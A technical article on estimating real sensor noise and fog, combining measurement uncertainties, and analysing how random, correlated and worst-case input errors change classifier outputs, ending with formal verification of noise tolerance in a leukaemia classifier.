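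Readings taken close together often share an error, for example because the afternoon sun warms the sensor's housing. JCGM warns that the usual formulas for the uncertainty of an average may then be inappropriate. In a simple model, each error consists of a fraction $\rho$ of the previous one plus something new. An average of $n$ such readings is about as precise as an average of

$$n\,\frac{1-\rho}{1+\rho}$$

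independent readings. A week of hourly comparisons gives 168 readings, but if $\rho$ is 0.9 they are worth only about nine. The engineer who treats them as independent will understate the uncertainty of the average by a factor of more than four.

Estimating a standard deviation precisely takes many readings, even when they are independent. According to JCGM, an estimate from 10 normally distributed readings is uncertain by 24%, and one from 50 readings by 10%.

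In *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations*, Scher and Trügler (2022) trained a network to predict poor visibility at Graz airport in Austria. Because hourly weather data are correlated in time, they used two weeks for training, the third week for validation and the fourth for testing, and repeated this pattern through 2022. If they had assigned hours at random, neighbouring hours of one foggy morning would have ended up in both the training and the test data.

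Scher and Trügler had no reference instrument for the network's ten inputs, which came from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather on a coarse grid. ERA5 includes ten alternative versions of each hour, and they used the spread between these versions as the noise. Each hour therefore had its own standard deviations and covariances between inputs. With this noise, the chance that the prediction changed was at most 50% for every hour in the test data, and close to zero for many.

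This is a sensible substitute for a field comparison and takes little work. But ten versions can differ from their average in at most nine independent directions, so with ten inputs, the estimated covariance matrix assigns no noise to at least one combination of inputs. The spread among the versions also excludes any error they all share.

A mean and a standard deviation don't describe some sensor errors well. In *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems*, Waite, Robey and colleagues (2023) studied a one-tenth-scale car that uses lidar to steer down a corridor. Metal and other reflective surfaces deflected some of its beams, so the lidar reported open space where there was a wall. In earlier experiments, there were far fewer crashes when researchers covered those surfaces.

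Waite and colleagues had logs of 115 real runs but no record of the car's exact position, so they estimated it from the logs. They calculated what a perfect lidar would have measured from each position and marked a beam as failed if its real reading differed from that by more than a threshold. They then trained a network to predict, from the position and the perfect scan, which beams would fail. In simulation, those beams return the lidar's maximum range and the others return the perfect reading. Like lidar's false returns in fog, this error cannot be expressed as a percentage of the reading. The method depends on the estimated positions, which came from a model of the car's motion and the same faulty scans.

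### Turning weather records into transmission

For fog, much of the evidence on magnitude comes from weather stations. With visibility $V$ by the 2% definition and an object at distance $d$, the transmission is

$$t = e^{-3.912\,d/V} = 0.02^{\,d/V}$$

For a station that uses the 5% definition, the base is 0.05. An engineer can take several years of readings, count how often visibility fell below a series of values, and convert each value into a transmission at the distances where the classifier has to work. The frequencies in this table are invented, but the transmissions are not:

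| Visibility | Share of hours below it | Transmission over 30 m | Transmission over 100 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 km | 20% | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| 4 km | 8% | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| 1 km | 2% | 0.89 | 0.68 |
| 200 m | 0.3% | 0.56 | 0.14 |

At this site, a camera that reads signs from 100 m would lose at least a third of the light from them in about 2% of hours. In those same hours, a camera that reads them from 30 m would lose at least about a tenth.

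The calculation also works in reverse. Suppose tests show that a classifier can cope with a dark surface that reads up to 30% too bright. For a surface brightness of 0.10 and an airlight of 0.8, the haze formula gives a 30% error at a transmission of 0.957. That means a visibility of about 4.5 km for a surface 50 m away, or about 1.8 km for one 20 m away. An operator can then use the weather record to find how many hours a year fall outside the tested range, which is more informative than the 30% figure.

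The record may not represent the place where the system operates. Airports tend to occupy open, flat ground, while a road a few kilometres away may cross a damp valley. Hourly readings miss short patches of fog, and many reports put all visibilities above 10 km into one category, although an object 500 m away can lose up to 18% of its light at those visibilities. In many places fog is most common around dawn, so a delivery vehicle that starts at five in the morning encounters fog far more often than the average over all hours.

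Estimates of how often rare values occur depend on few events. In the invented record, 0.3% of a year is 26 hours, which might be five or six foggy mornings. The next year could easily have half or twice as many.

Labels in weather datasets need the same care. Scher and Trügler call their task fog prediction, but their network predicts whether visibility is below 10 km, ten times the official limit for fog. Many of their positive cases could have been ordinary haze or rain, so the label alone would not give a reliable estimate of transmission.

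### Combining errors from several sources

Once each source has a standard deviation, JCGM combines independent sources by adding their squares:

$$u = \sqrt{\sum_i c_i^2\,u_i^2}$$

Here $u_i$ is the standard deviation from source $i$, and $c_i$ is how much the result changes when that source changes by one unit. For the voltmeter, the average of repeated readings had a standard deviation of 12 microvolts. Treating the specification's 15-microvolt limit as a hard limit gives a standard deviation of $15/\sqrt{3}$, or 8.7 microvolts. Together they give 15 microvolts rather than their sum of 21, because independent errors often partly cancel.

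A worst-case analysis adds the limits instead. If a thermometer can be wrong by up to 0.3 °C from calibration, 0.2 °C from drift and 0.1 °C from rounding, its error can reach 0.6 °C. The square root of the sum of the squared limits is only 0.37 °C, which some engineers treat as a limit. If the three errors are independent and all values within their limits are equally likely, the total error exceeds 0.37 °C in magnitude about 8% of the time. A proof that this noise can't change a label must therefore cover errors up to 0.6 °C.

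Adding squares also fails when errors have a common cause. JCGM describes ten resistors of 1,000 ohms, each calibrated against the same standard, which has an uncertainty of 0.1 ohms. Connected in series, they have a combined uncertainty of 1 ohm. The formula for independent errors gives 0.32 ohms, which would be correct only if errors in some resistors partly offset errors in others.

The opposite mistake is to count an error twice. If the room temperature varied while an engineer took repeated readings, the scatter in those readings already includes at least part of the effect of temperature. Adding the full temperature allowance from the data sheet would inflate the total.

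The formula for $u$ assumes that the result responds roughly linearly to small errors. Where it doesn't, engineers can draw random errors for all the sources, calculate the result and repeat this many thousands of times. A supplement to JCGM's guide, *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008), covers this method.

### From a distribution to a bound

Formal verification usually needs limits on the noise, while calibration and field comparisons mostly produce standard deviations. The usual conversion sets the limit at $k$ standard deviations. As with the small colour image earlier, a limit that covers nearly every error on one input can still fail for the whole set. If the errors are normal and independent, all $n$ of them stay within their limits with probability

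$$p = \big(2\Phi(k) - 1\big)^n$$

where $\Phi(k)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $k$. With 100 inputs, limits of three standard deviations contain all of the errors only about 76% of the time.

| Number of inputs | All errors within 3 standard deviations | $k$ needed for 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.7% | 2.6 |
| 10 | 97.3% | 3.3 |
| 100 | 76% | 3.9 |
| 1,000 | 7% | 4.4 |

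The limit on each input only has to grow slowly to maintain coverage as the number of inputs increases, but a larger box contains even more of the noise that never occurs. With 100 inputs, the corners of the box for 99% coverage are 39 standard deviations from the centre in a straight line. Real noise is about 10 standard deviations from the centre, and less than 11.7 in 99% of cases. A limit on that distance (an L2 limit, with each input's noise scaled by its standard deviation) therefore covers the same 99% and leaves out the corners. If a verifier finds a failure near a corner of the box, an engineer should check how probable that noise is before redesigning the network.

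Coverage of 99% may also be too low for a system that runs continuously. At 30 frames per second, noise that changes with every frame would exceed such a bound about once every three seconds.

The values of $k$ depend on the tails of the distribution, which engineers know least about. Suppose a field comparison contains 500 independent readings and no error above some limit. As a rule of thumb, we can then say with 95% confidence only that such errors occur in fewer than 3/500, or 0.6%, of readings. If they did occur in 0.6%, a classifier with 100 such inputs would receive at least one such error in 45% of cases. A limit of 3.9 standard deviations, which errors should exceed about once in 10,000 readings, is therefore an extrapolation from the middle of the distribution. This extrapolation can be wrong, since Wei and colleagues found that read noise has heavier tails than a normal distribution.

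A known bias should go into the bound separately, as $|\text{bias}| + k\sigma$. Engineers sometimes include the bias in the standard deviation instead, which makes the bound larger than necessary when $k$ is large.

### Checking simulated noise against recordings

A noise model with carefully measured parameters can still be wrong, so it needs to be tested against real data. For this test, Bhatt and Kaiser used a noise-removal network that had not been trained on images from their cameras. If simulated noise resembles real noise, the network should remove both about equally well. Comparing simulated and real images pixel by pixel doesn't work, because random noise makes even two real photographs of the same scene differ at nearly every pixel.

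They compared their own noise model with the noise profile that the manufacturer stores in each raw file. For the iPhone's main camera, the network's score on pictures with simulated noise differed from its score on real photographs by 5.3 decibels when the noise came from the stored profile, and by 1.9 decibels when it came from their model. The remaining gap means that the network left about one and a half times as much squared error in the real photographs as in the simulated ones, so their simulated noise was still too easy to remove.

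They also took their test pictures from the photographs they had used to tune the model, so the result may be somewhat too favorable. On the Sony A7R III, which needed no tuning, their model and Adobe's profile did almost equally well, with gaps of 1.31 and 1.36 decibels.

Waite and colleagues point out that comparing lidar scans beam by beam can also mislead. If the simulation puts a false gap one beam to the left of the real one, the measured difference is large, even though the car may steer the same way. They therefore compared steering commands and crashes. The average difference in steering was small, but the largest was the full steering range of 30 degrees.

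They ran four steering programs with simulated noise and compared the share of crash-free runs with the share on the real track. They trained five noise models, and the table shows two of them. One predicted every beam correctly in 87% of the training scans, and the other did so in all of them.

| Steering program | Safe runs, real car | Safe runs, 87% model | Safe runs, 100% model |
|---|---|---|---|
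| 1 | 80% | 88% | 97% |
| 2 | 90% | 92% | 74% |
| 3 | 90% | 98% | 91% |
| 4 | 0% | 29% | 27% |

Waite and colleagues describe the simulated and real results as very close. That seems fair for the first three programs with the 87% model. However, the fourth program never completed a safe run in reality, yet it was safe in more than a quarter of the simulated runs with each of the five noise models. The simulation therefore overestimated the safety of the least safe program. The model that reproduced the training scans perfectly was no better overall at predicting crashes, perhaps because it had overfitted to those scans. There was too little data to set any runs aside for testing.

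A similar check for an image classifier takes little equipment. An engineer can photograph a textured scene a few hundred times in dim light and count how often the label changes between frames. The engineer then averages the frames to get a nearly clean picture, adds simulated noise to it a few hundred times, and counts the label changes again. If the label changes much more often in the real frames, the noise model is missing something that matters to this classifier, even if the model's variance is right. Fog is harder to check because the clean and foggy pictures are taken at different times, and the sun and parked cars will have moved in between.

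### When the magnitudes are chosen for convenience

Testers may choose a round noise level, such as 1% on every input, because measuring the real noise is slow. For the sensor in the specification example, 1% is too low at readings below 20, where the specification allows more than 1%, rising to more than 10% at a reading of 1. At readings near 100, 1% is higher than necessary. A network could therefore fail the test because of noise that the sensor can't produce and, after someone fixes that, still misread small values in service.

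Ready-made magnitudes carry a similar risk. Bhatt and Kaiser note that most researchers take noise profiles from raw files because calibration is laborious. This shortcut did almost no harm on the Sony cameras. On the iPhone 11 Pro, however, the profile levelled off at high ISO, like the noise measured on plain boards, and the profiles for the iPhone 15 Pro had the same fault. Checking only a Sony would not have revealed it. The severity levels of ImageNet-C have no physical unit, so researchers can use them to rank networks but not to determine whether a network is safe in a given fog.

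Convenience also leads people to simulate independent errors of equal size, which may be good enough for some classifiers. Scher and Trügler estimated how likely individual predictions were to survive noise, first with independent errors and then with randomly chosen correlations between the inputs, keeping the total variance the same. The estimates hardly changed for a 32-input network trained on radar data, but they changed noticeably for a four-input classifier of iris flowers. If the correlations are unknown, running the test with several plausible sets of them will at least show whether they matter for the classifier being tested.

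## Why a small relative change can alter the output

The simplest classifier is a weighted sum. It multiplies each input $x_i$ by a weight $w_i$, adds a constant $b$, and chooses between two classes by the sign of the score

$$s = w\cdot x + b = \sum_i w_i x_i + b$$

Noise that changes the inputs by $\delta$ changes the score by $w\cdot\delta$. The label flips if this change has the opposite sign to the score and is larger in magnitude, regardless of the noise's size relative to the inputs. Errors of under 1% can therefore flip the label if enough inputs have them and they all push the score the same way. A 40% error in an input with zero weight has no effect on the score.

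A classifier with 10,000 inputs, each equal to 1, might have 5,500 weights of +0.01, 4,500 weights of −0.01 and $b$ = −9.5. (These weights apply to raw readings, so they already include the division by the standard deviation from normalisation.) Its score is then 55 − 45 − 9.5 = 0.5.

That 0.5 is what remains after contributions totalling 100 have almost cancelled. If every input changes by 0.5% in its least favourable direction, the sum changes by 0.5 and the score reaches zero. For relative noise of up to ε percent on every input, the smallest ε that can reach the boundary is

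$$\varepsilon_{\min} = 100\,\frac{|s|}{\sum_i |w_i x_i|}$$

A linear classifier is therefore fragile when its score is small compared with the contributions that make it up.

### Distance to the boundary

The decision boundary of this classifier is the set of inputs where $s = 0$. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise*, give the distance to it for every Lp norm. For the three common norms, the formulas and the results for the example are:

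| Measure of the change | Distance | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Largest change in any input (L∞) | $\lvert s\rvert / \sum_i \lvert w_i\rvert$ | 0.005 |
| Straight-line length (L2) | $\lvert s\rvert / \sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2}$ | 0.5 |
| Sum of all changes (L1) | $\lvert s\rvert / \max_i \lvert w_i\rvert$ | 50 |

If only one input changes, it has to change by the full L1 distance to flip this label. That distance is 50, or 5,000% of the input's value, so noise on a single input is very unlikely to be enough. If all the inputs change together, each has to change by only half a percent.

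With more than two classes, $s$ is the winning class's score minus a rival's, and each rival has its own boundary. The nearest boundary need not belong to the runner-up. Suppose one rival's score is 0.2 below the winner's and their weights differ by a vector of length 0.1, which puts the boundary 2 units away. Another rival's score is 0.5 below the winner's, but their weights differ by a vector of length 1, so that boundary is only 0.5 units away. The confidence a network outputs depends on the gaps between scores, not on these lengths. This may partly explain why some labels in Cidon and colleagues' comparison of phones flipped even though the network had been very confident.

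### Worst-case, random and shared changes

The 0.5% change that flips the example has to lower 5,500 particular inputs and raise the other 4,500. No instrument is likely to produce that pattern by accident. If the errors are independent and random instead, most of them cancel. With a standard deviation of σ on each input, the standard deviation of the score is

$$\sigma\sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

The square root is exactly 1 in the example, so the label flips with probability $\Phi(-0.5/\sigma)$:

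| Standard deviation on each input | Chance that the label flips |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | less than 1 in $10^{2000}$ |
| 10% | 1 in 3.5 million |
| 25% | 2.3% |
| 50% | 16% |
| 100% | 31% |

Random noise has to be about $\sqrt{d}$ times as large as the worst-case change before it flips the label with appreciable probability, where $d$ is the number of inputs. For 10,000 inputs, the factor is about 100. If the weights are of similar size, the total effect of errors that all shift the classifier's score in the same direction grows in proportion to $d$, while the typical total effect of independent errors grows only with $\sqrt{d}$.

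In a third case, every input falls by the same 5%, as happens when an instrument's gain drifts. The positive contributions then shrink by 2.75 and the negative ones by 2.25, so the score falls by 0.5 and reaches zero. A 5% rise would double the score to 1.0 and make the label less likely to change.

The angle θ between the change and the weights explains all three results. Since $w\cdot\delta = \lVert w\rVert\,\lVert\delta\rVert\cos\theta$, a change can reach the boundary only if its length is at least

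$$\lVert\delta\rVert = \frac{|s|}{\lVert w\rVert\,|\cos\theta|}$$

The worst-case change has a cosine of 1 and a length of 0.5. The uniform shift has a cosine of 0.1, so it must be ten times as long. Independent noise typically has a cosine of around 0.01, because a random direction in 10,000 dimensions is almost perpendicular to any given one.

The effect of a uniform shift depends on the balance of positive and negative weights. If 60% of the weights were positive and the score was still 0.5, a shift of 2.5% would be enough to change the label. If 50.5% were positive, it would take 50%, about as much as random noise. If exactly half were positive, no uniform shift could change the label. A classifier that compares neighbouring pixels has weights that roughly sum to zero, so brightening the whole picture has little effect on its score.

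Haze changes a picture in a more complicated way. When it lies evenly over objects at one distance, it replaces each input $x_i$ with $t\,x_i + (1-t)B$. Putting this into the formula for the score gives

$$s_{\text{haze}} = t\,s_{\text{clear}} + (1-t)\,s_{\text{blank}}$$

where $s_{\text{blank}}$ is the score of a blank picture as bright as the airlight. If the airlight in the example is 0.8, a blank picture scores −1.5, and the label flips once haze has replaced a quarter of the light. By then each input has fallen by 5%, as in the gain example. If the airlight is brighter than 1, the score rises and the label never flips. So for a linear classifier, haze of this kind can change a label only if the classifier assigns the other class to a blank picture.

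Real errors are often partly shared. If every pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, the variance of the score is

$$\sigma^2\Big[(1-\rho)\sum_i w_i^2 + \rho\Big(\sum_i w_i\Big)^2\Big]$$

which is $\sigma^2(1 + 99\rho)$ in the example. A correlation of 0.01, which an engineer comparing two pixels might well take for zero, nearly doubles the variance. With a correlation of 0.1, the noise needed for a 16% chance of a flip drops from 50% to 15% per input. Franceschi and colleagues cover the general case. For noise with covariance matrix Σ, they prove that the amount needed is, up to constants, the distance to the boundary multiplied by

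$$\frac{\lVert w\rVert_2}{\lVert\sqrt{\Sigma}\,w\rVert_2}$$

where the entries on Σ's diagonal sum to 1.

Errors from separate sources add up in the score, so two errors that rarely or never change the label on their own can change it often together. A gain error of −4% lowers the example's score to 0.1 but doesn't change the label. Random noise of 10% alone would flip the label once in 3.5 million readings. With both errors, the label flips in 16% of readings. Testing a classifier against one source at a time would miss their combined effect.

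### Neural networks as nearly linear classifiers

Many parts of a neural network are close to weighted sums, although the network as a whole is not one. The most common kind of unit adds up its weighted inputs, then outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. The whole network is exactly linear as long as no unit switches between these two states.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that tiny changes can cause networks to misclassify inputs mainly because of this near-linearity, rather than the extreme nonlinearity proposed in earlier explanations. If the average size of a weight is $m$ and each of $n$ inputs changes by $\epsilon$, the score can change by $\epsilon m n$, which grows with the number of inputs even when $\epsilon$ stays the same.

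"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" tested this idea by calculating the network's gradient, which gives how fast the training error rises with each input, and moving every input by a fixed amount, ϵ, in the direction that raised the error. For a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s, setting ϵ to a quarter of the range from black to white raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%. A nonlinear network that read all ten digits misclassified 89.4% of the altered images. A quarter of the range is a large change, though the digits remain easy to read. For one photograph and a larger network, a change of about one level in an 8-bit file was enough to change the output.

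Goodfellow and colleagues also trained networks on digits with random noise of the same size as the changes made along the gradient. These networks still misread 86% to 90% of the images altered along the gradient, while training on such altered images cut the error rate to 17.9%. The researchers explain that random noise with independent errors has an expected effect of zero on any weighted sum, so it rarely makes a training example harder.

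More inputs make a classifier more fragile only if its score grows more slowly than the total size of their contributions. Suppose a sharper camera replaces each input in the example with four identical ones, each with the old weight, and $b$ also quadruples. The score and the total size of the contributions both grow fourfold, so a worst-case change must still be 0.5% to alter the output. The effect of independent noise on the score only doubles, so the classifier tolerates twice as much of it.

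*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption of linearity by finding every point at which a network switches from one linear piece to another along a line from an image to its altered version. The line crossed many pieces, usually more than a line in a random direction did. The paper concludes that this contradicts the linear explanation. The result rules out the strict version, in which the network is linear all the way from the image to its altered version. But the argument about distances needs only a nearly flat boundary. The slope may change very little from one piece to the next, and a count of pieces doesn't measure that change.

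### How flat the boundary has to be

*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) studied the gap between worst-case and random noise for two-class problems and established the $\sqrt{d}$ factor for linear classifiers. *Robustness of classifiers* extended the result to curved boundaries. It measures curvature by fitting the largest possible ball against each point of the boundary, from either side. The curvature is 1 divided by the radius of the smallest of these balls.

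Curvature matters because random noise must move an input hundreds of times farther than the distance to the nearest boundary point to change the output. Over that distance, even a gentle bend can bring the boundary much closer or take it out of reach. For purely random noise on a 224 by 224 pixel colour image, the theorem requires the boundary's radius of curvature to be at least 750,000 times the distance to the boundary. This condition guarantees the result but may be stricter than necessary.

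The same theorem covers noise that is partly random. Suppose the noise can only be a mixture of $m$ randomly chosen patterns, and that it happens to be the worst such mixture. The length needed is then about

$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{m}}$$

times the distance to the boundary. With $m$ at 1% of $d$, the factor is only 10, so noise that is overwhelmingly random can still be dangerous if its few free choices turn out badly.

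Haze with a single unknown density has $m = 1$, for which the theorem predicts a factor of 100 in the 10,000-input example. The uniform shift needed a factor of only 10. The two results are consistent because the theorem assumes random patterns, and a uniform shift isn't random with respect to weights of which 55% share a sign. One demonstration in the paper also used nonrandom patterns, which were copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" in various sizes and places, with about one pattern for every 228 pixel values. A mixture too faint to see changed the label to "pineapple". A search chose the mixture, so the demonstration doesn't show how often a natural pattern would do the same.

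For four image networks, the measured lengths were on average within 10% of $\sqrt{d/m}$ times the distance to the nearest error that a search could find. The smallest $m$ measured was $d/100$, so these measurements don't cover a single random direction. Cross-sections of the boundaries looked nearly flat except where the boundaries of different classes met, and the curvature in those cross-sections satisfied the theorem's condition for an $m$ of about $d/1000$. The paper doesn't measure the full curvature, because that is difficult in so many dimensions.

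Franceschi and colleagues later added random noise to 200 photographs and measured how much was needed to make VGG-19, a well-known image network, mislabel 1.5% of the noisy copies. They also estimated this amount from the distance to the decision boundary, and the estimate was close for several kinds of noise. It uses one constant, which they had fitted on a linear classifier of digits and did not refit for VGG-19.

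They also used the formula to predict the effect of rounding. As predicted, most photographs kept their label when stored with only 3 bits, or 8 levels. However, they added dithering, a small variation that stops neighbouring pixels from all rounding the same way. In the 10,000-input example every input has the same value, so without dithering every rounding error would be the same, making rounding a uniform shift. The result is therefore weaker evidence for images with large plain areas and no dithering.

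Franceschi and colleagues also tested noise on bright pixels only, a rough imitation of shot noise, but the results fitted the theory less well. The theory predicted a narrow range for the amount of noise needed to change the output, and most of 30,000 photographs fell roughly within it. Photographs with many white pixels sometimes tolerated more noise than the upper limit. Franceschi and colleagues suggest that white pixels often belong to the background, so the classifier's boundary isn't randomly oriented with respect to them.

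### From an error rate to the nearest error

For a flat boundary, the flip probability also works in reverse. If random noise with standard deviation σ causes an error rate of μ, the nearest error is at a distance of

$$D = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ is the number of standard deviations below which a fraction μ of a normal distribution lies. In the 10,000-input example, noise of 25% flips the label 2.3% of the time, and 2.3% of a normal distribution lies more than two standard deviations below its mean. The formula gives 2 × 0.25, which is the correct distance of 0.5.

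Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, used this formula to ask whether errors are surprisingly close to ordinary images. In their example, an error rate of 1% in noise with a σ of 0.1 puts the nearest error 0.23 from the original image. A typical noisy copy of a 32 by 32 pixel colour image is 5.54 from the original, more than 20 times as far.

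Tests on several image networks compared the noise level σ at which each image had a 1% error rate with the distance to the nearest error that a search could find. Most results were close to the prediction for a flat boundary. The network that deviated most had been trained on deliberately altered images, and its errors were farther away than predicted. A search can miss the nearest error, so the measured distances are upper limits.

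The formula can mislead, as one photograph from Ford and colleagues shows. With noise of 0.08, the network labelled 0.1% of noisy copies "miniature poodle". The formula put the nearest such error at a distance of 0.246, and a search found one fairly close to that, at 0.189. But a search for any wrong label found "indri", a kind of lemur, at 0.024. If the boundary with "indri" were also flat, 38% of the noisy copies would have crossed it. Ford and colleagues don't report how many did.

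They also use the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which holds for boundaries of any shape. If a fraction μ of the noisy copies of an image are errors, and μ is below one half, then at least half of the noisy copies lie within $-\sigma\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ of an error. For a given error rate, errors are as far away as possible when the boundary is flat. Frequent errors in noise therefore guarantee that small harmful changes exist, at least for noisy images. The converse need not hold, because the errors near an image could fill a region so small that random noise almost never lands in it.

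Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness*, developed the calculation for networks with many classes. For two classes, the chance that the label survives is

$$p = \Phi\!\left(\frac{s}{\sigma\,\lVert\nabla s\rVert}\right)$$

where $\nabla s$ is the gradient of the score and takes the place of the weights. With more classes, adding up the chances of crossing each boundary would count some noisy copies twice. Han and colleagues found that the boundaries with different classes tend to point in related directions, so they calculate the chance of crossing any of them from a joint distribution. Estimating the same number by adding noise repeatedly took about 10,000 noisy copies per image. Their formula is exact for linear classifiers, and its error grows with the curvature of the boundary and the size of the noise.

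They also show that the noise needn't be normal. If it is independent across many inputs and no small group of inputs dominates, its weighted sum is nearly normal anyway. The heavy tails that Wei and colleagues measured in read noise should therefore matter little to a classifier that combines thousands of pixels with similar weights, but they could matter a great deal to one that uses five readings.

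### When a tiny harmful change predicts ordinary errors

Even when an imperceptible change can fool a network, independent noise on many inputs usually will not. In the earlier camera example, noise in good light was about 1.4 levels out of 255, or 0.0055 of full scale. The error at a distance of 0.23 is then 42 standard deviations away, so noise will never reach it. A dark surface in dim light had noise of 19 levels, which puts the same error about 3.1 standard deviations away. If the boundary is flat and every pixel is that noisy, about one frame in a thousand will be wrong.

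The conclusion is more likely to hold for classifiers with few inputs. For the leukaemia network's five genes, $\sqrt{d}$ is 2.2, so random noise need not be much larger than the worst-case change to alter the output. The conclusion is also more likely to hold when an instrument's errors line up with the weights, as the uniform shift partly does.

An input near the decision boundary can be less likely to change class under noise than one farther away. Scher and Trügler argue that the distance to the nearest error isn't a valid measure of how well a prediction withstands natural noise. Suppose a classifier uses two sensors, with error standard deviations of 0.2 and 2 units. One patient's readings are 1 unit from the boundary, and only an error in the precise sensor could move them across it. Another patient's readings are 2 units away, and only an error in the imprecise sensor could move them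 across. The chance that the classification changes is less than one in a million for the first patient and 16% for the second.

Training can also increase the distance to the boundary without helping against noise. Ford and colleagues tested a digit classifier trained to resist small worst-case changes. In Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.3, it was right 78.2% of the time, compared with 96.9% for an ordinarily trained network. The resistant network appears to work by turning each pixel black or white at a threshold, which removes small changes completely but not large ones. Training on Gaussian noise also made some of their image networks less accurate in artificial fog. Moving the boundary away in random directions doesn't necessarily move it away in the direction of fog.

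Waite and colleagues classify natural noise by how abruptly it changes. They call noise that varies slowly from place to place "benign", even when it is large, because a network can easily learn to cope with it. They call abrupt errors, such as their car's deflected lidar beams, "adversarial", although nobody intends them. But steady noise is easier to learn only if the training includes it. Being steady does not make a 5% gain error less harmful to a network that was never trained on one.

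### A few fragile inputs and many readings

Shafique and colleagues identified inputs near the boundary as the vulnerable ones, and the flip formula shows how strongly the risk can concentrate there. With noise of 0.1 along the line to the boundary, an input at a distance of 0.1 flips 16% of the time, one at 0.2 flips 2.3% of the time, and one at 0.5 flips once in 3.5 million readings. If 1,000 test inputs are spread evenly over distances from 0 to 5, about eight will flip in one noisy pass through the set. The 20 nearest the boundary account for 79% of all flips, and the 40 nearest for 98%. These flips would barely change average accuracy, even though some of the 20 nearest inputs are almost as likely to be wrong as right.

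Stronger noise spreads the errors across more images. Ford and colleagues calculated an error rate for every image in a test set, using a network trained and tested on noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. About 40% of the images had an error rate of at least 0.1%, and they concluded that the network's reduced accuracy was not due to just a few images. But 0.1% is a low threshold, so the errors can still be concentrated among images with much higher rates. If the distances were evenly spread and the boundaries flat, about 13% of the images would account for four fifths of the errors.

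A deployed classifier also classifies the same scene many times. At 30 frames per second, a sign in view for three seconds gives 90 frames. If independent noise flips the label on 2.3% of frames, there is an 87% chance that at least one of the 90 labels is wrong. Even a flip with a probability of one in 3.5 million per frame would occur about once every 32 hours of continuous operation. The effect of these errors depends on how the software uses the labels. A car that brakes at the first "stop sign" label can react to a single error, while one that takes a majority vote over the 90 frames would almost never be wrong because of independent noise.

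Voting doesn't help when the frames share their error. A gain error of −6% moves the 10,000-input example past the boundary in every frame, so without other noise all 90 votes are wrong. A gain error of −4% leaves the label correct, but adding 10% random noise makes 16% of the frames wrong. A majority vote would correct those errors. However, the operator would have no warning that drift to −6% would make 84% of the frames wrong, and the majority vote with them.

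## Formal analysis of noise tolerance

Formal verification of a classifier covers every noise pattern in a stated range, not only the patterns that someone tested. Given an input and a noise range, a verifier finds a noisy version of the input that the network puts in another class (a counterexample), proves that none exists, or runs out of time.

Suppose a small network reads two sensors, which report 100 and 80. Its one hidden unit subtracts the second reading from the first and outputs the difference, or zero if the difference is negative. The class is "normal" if the output is above 10. With relative noise of up to 5%, the first reading is between 95 and 105 and the second between 76 and 84. The difference is then at least 11, so none of the infinitely many possible pairs of readings changes the class. With 6% noise, the readings 94 and 84.8 are a counterexample, because their difference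 is 9.2. The tolerance for this input is about 5.56%.

Larger networks are harder to verify because simple ranges lose information from layer to layer. If one unit subtracts a second reading, between 76 and 84, from a first reading, between 95 and 105, the difference is between 11 and 29. If another unit then adds the second reading back, the result is just the first reading, which is always above 90. But a verifier that only adds the two ranges gets 87 to 113, so it can't prove this. Fast verifiers allow some ranges to be too wide, so they are sometimes inconclusive. Exact verifiers separately check the cases where each unit outputs zero and where it doesn't. Each unit can double the number of cases, so twenty units can produce about a million, though many units never switch between zero and nonzero within a small noise range.

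### FANNet step by step

Naseer, Minhas and colleagues (2019), in *FANNet*, used model checking, which describes a system as a set of states and searches them for a violation of a stated property. Their procedure has six steps:

1. Translate the trained network's weights and activation functions into the language of nuXmv, an existing model checker.
2. Run this model without noise and compare its answers with the known labels, to check the translation.
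3. Choose a large noise range and let the noise on each input be any whole percentage within it.
4. Add the noise to the raw inputs, normalise them and calculate the class.
5. Search for noise that makes the class wrong. If nuXmv finds some, store it as a counterexample, exclude it and search again.
6. Shrink the range until no counterexample remains for any test input that the network classifies correctly without noise. This range is the network's noise tolerance.

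Naseer's pseudocode represents the choice of noise in step 3 of the procedure as a random draw. Random draws cannot prove that no counterexample exists, so the guarantee depends on nuXmv checking every possible choice.

The number of states grows quickly with the number of noisy inputs and the range of noise. With two inputs, two classes and noise of either 0 or 1 on each input, there are four noise combinations. Each can lead to either class, which makes nine states including the starting one. A heart-disease network with four noisy inputs and a range of ±10% has 388,963 states.

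### The leukaemia study

FANNet's case study is the leukaemia network mentioned earlier, which distinguishes acute lymphoblastic leukaemia (ALL) from acute myeloid leukaemia (AML). Naseer and colleagues selected the five most informative of the 7,129 gene measurements for each patient. They trained the network, which has one hidden layer of 20 nodes, on 38 samples and tested it on 34. It classified 32 of the test samples (94.12%) correctly, and the noise analysis covers only those 32.

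No noise of up to ±11% changed any of the 32 answers. Naseer also lists the result for each sample at higher levels, which gives these totals:

| Relative noise of up to | Samples whose class can change |
|---|---|
| 11% | 0 of 32 |
| 20% | 3 of 32 |
| 30% | 5 of 32 |
| 40% | 8 of 32 |

The tolerance of 11% is that of the most fragile sample. Most of the others could tolerate several times as much noise, and some kept their class even at 50%. The next patient's sample may tolerate less than 11%. If new patients resemble the 32, the chance that the next correctly classified sample is more fragile than all of them is 1 in 33.

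The result also covers only whole-percentage errors. There are 23 from −11% to +11%, so five genes give 6,436,343 combinations per sample, none of which includes an error of, say, 10.5%. This wouldn't matter for a linear classifier, because its worst combination always has every input at its limit, which is a whole percentage here. The output of a network with hidden units can vary nonlinearly between the tested values, so a counterexample could in principle exist there.

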